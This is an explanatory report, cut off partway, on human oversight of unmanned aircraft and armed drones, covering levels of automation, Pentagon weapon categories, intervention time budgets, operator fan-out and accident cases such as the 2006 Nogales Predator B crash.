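# Human override of unmanned aircraft, and what simulated tests can show about it

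## How an unmanned aircraft is controlled

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, flies with no pilot on board. Some are quadcopters that fit in a backpack, while others are the size of a small airliner and stay in the air for a day or more. People on the ground still decide where the aircraft goes and what it does there, so engineers treat it as one part of an unmanned aircraft system. The system also includes a ground control station (anything from a tablet to a cabin full of screens), a data link that carries radio messages between the station and the aircraft, the software at both ends, and a crew.

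The crew's work is divided among a vehicle operator, who flies the aircraft; a sensor operator, who handles the camera and other payload; and a mission commander, who is responsible for the whole task. One person sometimes fills two of these roles. Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, and nearly all had served in at least one of them. The word "operator" here covers anyone who flies the aircraft, supervises it or authorises its actions from elsewhere.

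### One command out, one report back

To make a survey aircraft climb from 300 metres to 400, the operator types the new altitude at the console and confirms it. Software in the station turns the entry into a short digital message, and a transmitter sends it to the aircraft, either directly or by satellite. A receiver on board passes the message to the flight computer. The flight computer compares 400 metres with the altimeter's reading, calculates that the aircraft is 100 metres too low, and moves the throttle and elevator itself to add power and raise the nose. It repeats the comparison many times a second until the aircraft reaches 400 metres.

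The aircraft reports its altitude back the same way. The flight computer combines the altimeter reading with position, speed and remaining fuel or battery charge, the aircraft's transmitter sends the data down, and the station displays the altitude on a screen. The displayed altitude is always slightly out of date. If no reading arrives, the operator cannot tell from that alone whether the aircraft missed the command or is climbing as told with a broken downlink. The crew has a lost link when either commands or status data stop getting through.

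### Loops inside loops

The climb involved a control loop of repeated measurement, comparison and correction. A flying drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), runs several such loops at once, one inside another. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes three. The innermost loop, guidance and motion control, keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next loop, navigation, keeps it on its route, on time and out of no-fly zones. In the outermost loop, mission and payload management, somebody monitors the sensor data and decides how to respond. A person or a program must also monitor the health of the aircraft's systems alongside all three loops, and a busy human soon neglects this.

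The order of the loops matters because a failure in an inner loop disrupts the ones outside it. A stalled aircraft cannot navigate, and a lost one cannot search the right valley. Whoever is running the loops must therefore attend to the inner ones first, and an operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the rest. Cummings and colleagues blame numerous crashes of the Predator, an American military drone with a crew of two, on operators who were overloaded or who attended to the wrong loop first. Accident rates were high in that period. Cook and Smallman cite a combined rate of 9.31 accidents per 100,000 flight hours for the US Air Force's three largest unmanned types, against 3.03 for its whole fleet. Both figures date from 2012, and they do not separate accidents caused by overloaded operators from those caused by engine failure.

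An autopilot takes over the inner loops and frees that attention. Experiments on how many vehicles one person can handle show how much it frees. In a study of Tomahawk cruise missiles, automation did all the flying and navigating, and people only chose where to redirect each missile. Cummings and colleagues report that one operator could manage up to twelve. For armed drones on a mission to suppress air defences, where the workload is heavier, they put the number at five. These are laboratory figures, and reviewers disagree on the Tomahawk one. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, put the ceiling in the same experiment at sixteen.

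### Remote piloting and supervisory control

In remote piloting, the operator closes the innermost control loop by hand, so nobody is controlling the aircraft if the operator lets go. The operator watches video or instruments, moves a stick, sees the result and moves the stick again.

In supervisory control, the operator sets goals and monitors the aircraft while automation does the moment-to-moment flying. Chen and colleagues, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, divide the supervisor's job into five roles, usually performed in order: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In a search for a missing boat, the operator plans by choosing the stretch of sea to cover, then teaches the automation by entering the search pattern and altitude. The operator monitors the flight and intervenes if there is a problem, such as fog in the search area. Afterwards, the operator learns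 from how the search went and uses that to plan the next one better. The roles depend on one another, so a search that is badly planned or entered needs more monitoring and intervention later.

An operator intervenes by changing what the aircraft is doing or is about to do, and this is an ordinary part of supervising it. An override is a stronger form of intervention, in which the operator cancels or replaces something the automation has selected.

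Few unmanned aircraft use only one control mode. A crew may land a drone by hand after eight hours on autopilot. By 2007, according to Cummings and colleagues, every unmanned aircraft in the US military's inventory ran under some degree of supervisory control. It is more useful to identify which control loops the automation is running at a given moment, and how much control the operator keeps over each, than to classify the aircraft by mode.

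### Levels of automation

The usual vocabulary for how much say the human has comes from research on remotely controlled submersibles with mechanical arms. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Later researchers reworded the levels. The version that Chen and colleagues reproduce runs roughly as follows.

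| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator decides and acts with no help from the computer |
| 2 | The computer lays out all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time |
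| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the operator as necessary |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the operator |

Level 5 requires the operator's consent, while level 6 gives the operator a veto. If the operator does nothing, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

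A single number describes a whole aircraft badly. The same drone can hold its wings level at level 10 and leave the choice of what to photograph at level 1. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the work into four functions and letting designers choose a level for each:

- Gathering information: a camera turret turns by itself to keep a moving lorry in the picture.
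- Analysing it: software compares this morning's image of a road with yesterday's and marks what has changed.
- Deciding: a planning program picks a new route around a thunderstorm.
- Acting: the autopilot flies that route.

Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes the human's work rather than simply removing part of it. In Cook and Smallman's example, an operator must spot problems with the aircraft, such as falling oil pressure. With no automation, the operator reads every gauge. At the next level, software raises an alert for every value out of range, and the operator decides which alerts matter. At the level above that, the software passes on only a subset of those values for the operator to approve or dismiss. It then progresses to choosing the subset itself and giving the operator a limited time to object. At the highest level, the operator cannot review the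 choice.

The important change comes early, when the software starts choosing which values to pass on. From then on, the operator still has authority over everything on the screen but cannot see what the software left out. An operator who keeps the final decision may still be unable to correct a mistake made two functions earlier.

### From detection to a weapon's effect

This matters most when the aircraft is armed. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, lists the functions that software may perform leading up to a strike, and the list can be read as a sequence.

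A sensor first acquires an object on the ground, meaning that it picks the object out from its background. Software tracks the object from one image to the next. The object is then identified, for example as a tank or a tractor, and the system cues the operator, perhaps by drawing a box on the video. A person or the system selects the object as a target. If there are several targets, they must be ranked by priority. The weapon has to fire at the right moment, and in the last seconds before it hits, it may steer itself onto the target, which is called terminal guidance.

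A person can intervene at many points in this sequence. Before the aircraft takes off, a commander can limit the area, the hours and the kinds of target. An operator can check the identification, select the target, or give the order to fire. After release, an operator may still be able to call the weapon off if it has a working link and there is enough time. After the strike, a person can only assess the damage.

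Operators also give up control at different points in a flight. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target. The 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that operators largely piloted earlier versions by hand and gave up control only for the final dive.

The Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous so long as an operator decides which targets to engage, even if software does everything else on the list. Software may "identify" potential targets, but the department defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement, so the two differ only by a decision to attack. An operator who bases that decision on a box on a screen is relying on the software that drew the box.

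### Three categories of weapon

The directive has three terms for armed systems, and one of them is a subset of another.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch, qualify if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on.

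An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an ...". Under this definition, an operator may still be present and able to intervene.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects targets itself but lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions.

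In academic and public debate, people mostly use different terms, based on the idea of a decision loop. A human "in the loop" has to act before the weapon can attack, while a human "on the loop" watches and can interrupt. Writers often call a weapon that nobody supervises "out of the loop". Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and "on the loop" with operator-supervised.

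"In the loop" matches the semi-autonomous category only roughly, because the phrase suggests a person approving each shot and the category is wider than that. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. But according to Just Security, the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact without further orders.

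The directive's phrase "specific target group" leaves more room for interpretation. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An example in Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks nearby, it is hard to say whether they are attacking targets the commander selected or selecting their own, and the directive does not settle the question. A White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, but no new version had been reported by the start of December.

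### One aircraft, several labels

A weapon's category depends partly on what it can do and partly on what its users let it do. The US company Anduril makes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another as a swarm. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed the Altius with an "operator on the loop", meaning that the drone can run the whole mission while a person supervises. This puts it in the operator-supervised category. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator makes the final call to engage or abort. Under that procedure, it works as a semi-autonomous weapon. A commander could therefore change the weapon's category by changing the procedure, perhaps with no visible change to the aircraft. The category helps determine whether senior officials must approve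 the weapon.

STM, which makes the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish. But a 2021 United Nations report on the civil war in Libya described Kargu-2s being used against supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection between operator and munition. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes.

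The missing connection supports a weaker conclusion than those analysts drew. It would mean that nobody could have called the drone off at that moment, but it does not show who chose the target. An operator might have selected a particular convoy before the link went down, in which case the strike would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. If the drone instead searched for convoys on its own, it was an autonomous weapon. Determining which happened would require a record of what the operator selected, and when.

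## Forms of intervention and the time each one needs

An operator who sees a drone about to make a mistake may have half an hour to stop it, or only a few seconds. The time available depends partly on physics and partly on what the aircraft is set to do if the operator gives no instruction. Designers and commanders choose that setting long before the flight.

### Six forms of intervention

Consent and veto, levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, differ in what the system does when the operator doesn't respond. Under consent it waits for approval, and under veto it goes ahead unless the operator stops it in time. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a handbook for engineers who build military drones and robots, describes both as reviews at a checkpoint, where the person supervising looks at the behaviour the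 software has planned and either approves it or decides whether to step in.

An operator can redirect the aircraft, take manual control, abort a weapon or terminate the flight, whether or not the software prompts them to. For example, an operator can veto a strike by aborting the weapon or redirecting the aircraft.

| Form | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing | State of the aircraft afterwards |
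|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Approves a proposed action | The action does not happen | Carrying out the action if approved; otherwise still waiting |
| Veto | Cancels an announced action before a deadline | The action goes ahead | Flying on without having acted |
| Redirection | Gives the automation a new route, destination or task | The aircraft follows its old plan | Flying under automation, with the weapon as it was |
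| Manual takeover | Flies the aircraft by hand | The automation keeps flying | Flying, for as long as the operator keeps controlling it |
| Weapon abort | Cancels an attack or a firing sequence | The attack continues | Flying, with the weapon disarmed if the abort worked |
| Flight termination | Ends the flight on purpose | The flight continues | On the ground, probably damaged or destroyed |

Under consent, doing nothing can cause harm. An aircraft waiting for approval burns fuel, and a defensive gun waiting for approval lets the incoming missile through. The Department of Defense guide uses the word "consent" loosely. It allows a weapon to fire with the consent of a "control entity", which may be a person or software, provided the software applies criteria that an operator has set or checked. Elsewhere, it requires a human to approve every target that classification software recommends.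 In this report, consent always means a person's approval.

Redirection disturbs the flight least, because the autopilot keeps flying the aircraft throughout. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) tested people on a simulator with several kinds of redirection. Operators could drag a point on the map to bend an aircraft's route, or press a return-to-base button that deleted every remaining target and drew a straight line home. They lacked the authority to postpone a strike themselves, so they had to ask permission and wait five seconds for an answer. A request sent 15 minutes before the deadline almost always succeeded, while one sent just before it never did.

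Manual takeover moves the innermost control loop from the autopilot to a person, which helps when the autopilot is at fault, but it does not stop anything by itself. The operator first has to work out the aircraft's speed, height and attitude, and then has to keep flying it. The guide recommends that operators be able to take control "as appropriate and feasible", which could allow exceptions for aircraft that nobody could fly by hand over a slow link.

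A weapon abort leaves the aircraft flying. In one of the guide's examples, the abort switch requires two separate actions in a fixed order to prevent accidental activation. Firing likewise takes at least two separate messages, one to arm the weapon and one to fire it. Two actions take longer than one, so the controls must let a hurried operator complete both. Even after an abort, the crew should consider the system unsafe under the guide's rules until they have verified a safe state. For instance, a drone might fail to release a weapon and then fly home with it still on the rack.

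Flight termination can mean cutting the engine, opening a parachute, steering into the ground or setting off a self-destruct charge. Nobody can undo it, so the operator needs to know what is below the aircraft. According to the guide, a self-destruct should not damage other friendly craft or leave unexploded munitions behind.

### Why an aircraft cannot simply be switched off

A factory robot stops when someone cuts its power, but a boat whose power is cut drifts. The guide mentions an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. Its preset response left it spinning until it ran out of fuel, and the guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

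Cutting the power is not a safe way to stop an aircraft, which stays up only while air moves over its wings or rotors. A quadcopter that loses power at a height of 120 metres while flying at 15 metres per second hits the ground about five seconds later and 75 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. A winged drone that glides ten metres forward for each metre it sinks could land anywhere within three kilometres if its engine stopped at 300 metres. Cutting all power would also disable the steering, and it would not make any explosive on board harmless.

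Engineers plan for a safe state, a condition in which the aircraft no longer threatens people. The Department of Defense guide defines it more strictly, as one in which the system can do no harm to humans or anything else. No aircraft in flight fully meets that definition, because it could always fall, and the guide states that the right safe state depends on the surroundings. When a system powers up on the ground, a safe state has the propulsion off and the weapon disabled, but at 300 metres those settings would cause a crash.

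In the air, the usual choice is a holding pattern over empty ground with the weapon disarmed, which is safe for as long as the fuel lasts. If the engine fails, the best remaining option may be to glide to a chosen point or crash in an area the crew knows to be empty. The crew has to choose these places before takeoff, partly because the aircraft may have to use them after losing its link. The guide also recommends loading and energising weapons as late as possible, which keeps the aircraft close to a safe state for most of its flight.

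### The time budget

A weapon in motion cannot stop instantly either. An unguided bomb dropped from 3,000 metres takes about 25 seconds to reach the ground, ignoring air resistance. No command can affect it during the fall, so any intervention must come before release.

A guided munition can still steer, so the last moment to divert it comes later, but it comes before impact because turning takes time. The distance it moves aside is half its sideways acceleration multiplied by the square of the time. At 20 metres per second squared, about twice the pull of gravity, it moves 10 metres in one second and 40 metres in two. If its warhead endangers anyone within 40 metres, an order to divert it must take effect at least two seconds before impact to move the explosion that far.

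The time left to the operator is then a subtraction:

time to notice and decide = (distance ÷ speed) − final useless interval − link and display delay

Suppose this munition is 400 metres from its target and flying at 40 metres per second, so it will arrive in 10 seconds. Subtracting two seconds for the useless interval and two for delay leaves the operator six seconds to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the attack and finish working the abort control.

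Delays in both the video and the command link reduce the time left to abort. If video takes a second to reach the screen, a munition closing at 40 metres per second that appears to be 400 metres from its target is actually 360 metres away, and it gets closer still while the abort command travels back.

Forty metres per second is a realistic speed. AeroVironment's page for the *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, a current loitering munition, lists a loitering speed of 113 km/h (about 31 metres per second) and a sprint speed of 185 km/h (about 51 metres per second). With the same deductions, 400 metres leaves nearly nine seconds to decide at loitering speed and less than four at sprint speed.

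Distance sets a minimum link delay. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and back down. Receiving a picture and returning a command takes two such trips, or nearly half a second, plus the time equipment needs to compress, encrypt or relay the data. Over a direct radio link of 100 kilometres, the signal travels in well under a thousandth of a second, and almost all the delay comes from equipment.

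Operators usually add more delay than the data link. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated armed aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. After selecting an aircraft that had a problem, an operator took 81.5 seconds on average to work out a solution and send it. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was dealing with another aircraft, and 264 seconds when the operator had not realised they needed help.

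These times are a poor guide to how quickly an operator could press an abort button, because much of the work was replanning routes and schedules, the simulation ran several times faster than real time, and the paper is unclear about whether the averages are for single incidents or whole sessions. The proportions of waiting time are more useful than the times in seconds. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. An operator who has six seconds to intervene but is looking at something else may run out of time before starting to decide.

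Switching attention back to the right aircraft also takes time. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an aid that the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried for operators who switch between the cameras of two drones. The display zoomed out from the first scene, paused on an overview and zoomed in on the second, which took 7.5 seconds in the fully automatic version. Such transitions helped people decide where to point the new camera. But in the 400-metre case, the chance to abort would have passed before the transition finished.

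Checking the machine's work also takes time. In a separate experiment in the same programme, participants took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they stopped to check an imperfect planning aid's suggestions. A person with only six seconds is likely to drop such checks first, although they are a large part of why a person is there.

### Hard cases

A munition that has begun its dive fits more than one row of the table. According to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), which carries the manufacturer's announcement, a Switchblade attacks only with a person's consent, given by completing an arming sequence that confirms the target. Once the dive begins, the attack continues unless the operator intervenes, so the operator then has only a veto. The operator can order a "wave-off", which cancels the attack, and send the munition in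 again later. Because the aircraft is the weapon, a wave-off is both a weapon abort and a redirection. The munition stays in the air with its warhead on board, and the operator still has to confirm that the warhead is disarmed.

Published descriptions differ on how late a wave-off can come. The magazine Seapower reported that operators can abort "at any time" if they spot non-combatants too close to the target. The reference page *AeroVironment Switchblade* puts the limit for the smaller Switchblade 300 at a few seconds before impact, which is more physically plausible. If "a few" means two, the operator in the 400-metre case has six seconds to decide; if it means five, the operator has three.

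In a swarm, one command may start or stop many aircraft. The Department of Defense guide considers the case where one member does not carry out an order meant to put the whole group in a safe state, and it recommends that each aircraft be capable of an individual abort. The operator then has to see which of, say, 20 drones failed to comply, select it and send a second command. If the drones are diving, the operator must do all of this within the same six seconds. If the group abort takes two seconds to send and confirm, four seconds remain to find and stop the last drone. Terminating every flight at once would be quicker, but it would drop 20 aircraft and their warheads on whatever was below.

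A single approval for a swarm can leave it unclear what the operator approved. In Noah Tan's example in Just Security, a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive. Nobody has been slow and every control works, but the formation that the operator agreed to attack no longer exists. Tan argues that searching for the individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original approval. Tan adds that if the swarm then violated the laws of armed conflict, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the attack would be responsible.

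The sighting behind such an approval quickly goes out of date. Scouts saw the formation 20 minutes before the launch, and in that time a tank driving at 30 km/h can travel 10 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere within a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle covers less than 20 square kilometres. The search area grows with the square of the time, and so does the number of other things in it that a drone might mistake for one of the tanks.

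The guide recommends that approvals carry an expiry time suited to the mission. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a timeframe and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else end the engagement or get more input from an operator. If the formation had gone by the time the swarm arrived, the swarm could circle and request new approval. That requires a working link and enough fuel. If the link fails or the fuel runs out, the only default consistent with the original approval is not to attack.

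The directive's definitions suggest a partial answer. If a drone had kept one of the original tanks in view the whole time, it could fairly be described as attacking a target the operator selected. That description would not fit a drone that arrived later and looked for any tank of the right model, because under the directive a type of target does not count as a "specific target group".

### How many aircraft one person can serve

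The time budget assumes that the operator is already watching the right aircraft. When one person looks after several, researchers estimate the limit with a figure they call fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long an aircraft performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable level:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

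If each aircraft has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds, the operator can leave one aircraft unattended while serving four others for 15 seconds each, and then return to the first. The fan-out is therefore five.

Cummings and Mitchell pointed out that aircraft also wait, either in a queue or because the operator has not noticed them. They added this waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. With 15 seconds of waiting per interaction, the fan-out falls to three (60 divided by 30, plus one).

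Both versions assume identical aircraft doing independent tasks, with an operator who attends to one at a time. Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assume independent tasks in their work on teams of robots, and they note that mixed teams would raise additional issues. The assumption of independence does not hold when the members of a swarm depend on one another or when an operator commands the group as a whole. Averages also don't show when requests for help bunch together, and two aircraft can need help in the same second. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction.

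The simple formula also leaves the operator no rest, because five aircraft needing 15 seconds each fill the entire 75-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Four aircraft would keep this operator busy for 80% of the cycle, and three for 60%, so the workload limit also allows three. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in *Modeling Workload Impact* that vehicles wait longer when the operator is busier, so each added aircraft can lengthen the waits for all the others.

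In the experiment with four armed aircraft, participants worked with one of four levels of software support. The simplest was a table of times. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Including waits reduced the predicted capacity by 36% for the version with the veto and by up to 67% for the other levels. Automation removed much of the work, but operators still had to notice when a plan had gone wrong.

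An intermediate version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of their aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against applying them elsewhere.

A larger study, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme's *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, measured performance directly. In it, 64 people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles through a search of an unmapped building. Each mission lasted eight minutes, and any vehicle still inside at the end was lost. To pick up an object, the operator had to find an American city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting camera images. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles lost.

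Teams collected more objects as they grew to six vehicles, but going from six to eight brought no significant gain. Teams of four also lost more vehicles than teams of two, and teams of six or eight lost more than teams of four.

Some participants had vehicles that chose their own destinations and gave them 15 seconds to veto the choice, and some had software that suggested cities and was right about 70–75% of the time. Participants collected significantly more objects only when they had both aids. Neither aid significantly changed the number of vehicles lost, even though self-directing vehicles headed for an exit on their own in the last minute. Crandall and colleagues concluded that average neglect and interaction times are too crude to describe such teams. Their model uses the full spread of observed times and tracks which vehicle the operator chooses to help next.

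Fan-out measures routine service and is a poor guide to emergencies. In the example with a fan-out of five, an aircraft that needs help just as the operator turns to another waits 15 seconds. That may be fine for a survey drone that has drifted off its route, but a diving munition that allows only six seconds for intervention would already have hit. An operator who can look after five loitering munitions can therefore oversee perhaps one dive at a time, and somebody has to schedule the attacks within that limit.

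### Is combat too fast for a veto?

One argument for autonomous weapons, based on the same arithmetic, is that no person can usefully approve or stop a weapon that has to respond within a few seconds, and that a force that insists on trying will lose to one that does not.

The argument against requiring a separate approval for each target is strongest in missile defence. If a ship first detects ten missiles 14 kilometres away, approaching at 700 metres per second, they will arrive in 20 seconds. An operator would have two seconds to decide about each one, which is too little time.

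Directive 3000.09 exempts autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from the senior-official approval that other autonomous weapons need. The exemption covers only operator-supervised systems, and only materiel targets, meaning objects and not people. In these cases, the Department of Defense thus doesn't require a person to consent to each shot, but it does require one who can end an engagement. That person may be too late to stop the first bad shot but might still shut the system down in time to prevent later ones.

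The main reply to the speed argument is that people can exercise judgment earlier. A commander can draw a boundary on a map, set start and finish times, and restrict the kinds of target. The weapon's computer then checks its position and the time against those limits many times a second, without a communications link or a quick human reaction. The directive's rule on timeframe and area already requires something like this.

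The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would tighten the rule. It would require weapons that use artificial intelligence in targeting to have a designated set of targets as well as a designated time and area. The weapon could not widen these limits without explicit human authorisation. If it could not stay within them, it would have to terminate the engagement until an operator and a commander had evaluated the problem. The current directive lets the weapon continue after getting more input from an operator.

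The protection the limits give depends on what else is inside them. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, injured or planting a bomb. A boundary on the map can separate most targets from bystanders on an empty sea, but it separates very few in a city street, where people can also walk into the area after the commander has drawn it.

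Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, also describes a case in which human approval failed. In 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy movement. Ramos authorised the shooting, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He uses the case to argue for human judgment with better machine support. It is also evidence that a person's approval is only as reliable as the information behind it, and that a commander who sets limits hours ahead will have even less information.

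Fixing limits in advance also changes who selects the target, because the weapon, rather than a person, chooses within those limits. If a commander authorises attacks on any tank within a certain area for the next ten minutes and the weapon picks the tank, the weapon counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, however small the area.

The speed argument is weaker for attacks by loitering munitions, because the attacker usually decides when the dive begins, whereas a ship's defences must respond before an incoming missile hits. AeroVironment advertises more than 50 minutes of flight for the Switchblade 600 Block 2, and an operator can use some of that time to study the target while the munition circles. The operator has less time if the target is about to drive away, but seldom as little as six seconds. The operator can then use the seconds of the dive to watch for surprises, such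 as a bus pulling up beside the target. If the operator misses one, the limits on area and time restrict the damage.

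## Displays, alerts and controls for stepping in

An operator with six seconds to stop a diving munition cannot spend three of them looking for the right button. The time lost this way depends on the interface, meaning the screens, sounds and controls in the ground station.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets three rules for the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for example because it clearly shows which actions they have to perform and which the system will. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning the system's functions on and off. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, but their operators need the same things.

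The rules contain no numbers or layouts, so designers must work out what the rules mean for a particular aircraft. Suppose a search drone has spotted a vehicle and will fly lower to inspect it unless the operator objects. The operator needs to know five things.

| What the operator needs to know | What the screen might show | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the aircraft is doing and will do next | Circling at 120 m; will descend to 60 m | The operator mistakes a planned descent for a fault |
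| Who or what has control | Autopilot flying; commands accepted from console 2 | Two people give orders, or nobody does |
| How long remains | Descends in 15 seconds | The operator starts a check that takes 30 seconds |
| Which interventions are available | Hold, redirect or take over | The operator chooses one that cannot work |
| Whether a command was carried out | Hold sent, hold received, aircraft holding | The operator moves on too early or sends the command twice |

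The directive's interface rules do not mention the time remaining, and they leave open whether status feedback includes proof that a command worked. A designer could easily neglect both.

The station should subtract the link delay from the countdown itself, and disable the button once it is too late to press it.

Proof that a command worked has to come from the aircraft. When the operator presses "abort", the station can confirm only that it sent a message. A reply from the aircraft confirms that the message arrived. To confirm that the weapon is disarmed, a sensor on board has to measure the state of the arming mechanism and send back the result. If the label on the screen changes to "disarmed" as soon as the operator presses the button, it shows only what the operator ordered, and the weapon may still be armed.

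### The wrong lever at Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives an account of the crash timed to the second.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the second. Each had a condition lever, whose function depended on which console controlled the aircraft. On that console, the forward position let fuel into the engine, the middle position shut the fuel off, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, the lever controlled the camera's iris, and the agent usually left it in the middle position, which locked the iris.

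Shortly after the pilot began a shift at 03:00, the first console froze. The pilot decided to fly from the second and asked the agent to move. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and matching lever positions before the switch. The pilot, who was in a hurry, did not use the checklist and left the lever in the middle. The recorded data show what followed:

- 03:32:57: control passes to the second console.
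- 03:32:58: the lever is in the stop position.
- 03:33:01: an engine-out warning appears on the pilot's display.
- 03:33:15: the station loses the camera's video.
- 03:33:48: a speed warning appears, and the aircraft pitches up and then down.
- 03:34:11: the aircraft enters a left turn.
- 03:35:03: the station loses all remaining data and video.

The warning came four seconds after the switch, and the data continued for another two minutes. Moving the lever forward would have reopened the fuel valve and might have allowed a restart, but the pilot noticed only that the aircraft was losing height and did not know why. The station used the same warning tone for every fault, and the avionics technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed. The technician recalled the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too.

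The pilot then had the ground transmitter shut down so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure. The procedure was meant to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and follow a preset course, which it could not do without engine power. The shutdown also cut the last link through which anyone could have corrected the mistake, because the aircraft had already switched off its satellite link to save battery power. An instructor arrived soon afterwards and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft had dropped below the transmitter's line of sight, and nobody could send it commands. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, but no one was hurt.

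In *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays*, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues use the crash as an example of mode confusion, in which operators misunderstand or mix up the mode a system is in. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no condition lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. Pilots also switched consoles under pressure, usually because something had just failed. A log listed 16 earlier freezes involving this aircraft in under five months.

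The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. Customs and Border Protection had approved the pilot to fly only with an instructor in the station. The first two recommendations in the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) concern the equipment. The first was to have the manufacturer modify the system so that nobody could shut down the engine by accident. The second was to give clear visual and audible signs of critical faults, in order of urgency.

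Changing who has control of the aircraft should not change anything else. Before a switch, software could compare the lever positions on the two consoles and block the switch while they differ, whereas a checklist relies on a hurried person to make that comparison from memory or on paper. If the first console has frozen, the software could use the last settings the aircraft received.

### Two Watchkeeper crashes

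The British Army's Watchkeeper, a reconnaissance drone with a wingspan of about 11 metres, takes off and lands automatically. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the onboard computer has full authority over the flight controls, and the crew can control the aircraft only by sending the computer commands. The aircraft has no wheel brakes and stops by catching an arrestor with a hook.

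Watchkeeper WK006 crashed at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire on 2 November 2015. The head of the authority told the investigators to look for similarities with the loss of another Watchkeeper, WK031, a year earlier. They also had to check whether crews had applied safety advice issued between the two accidents, and whether the crews' manuals had enough information for emergencies.

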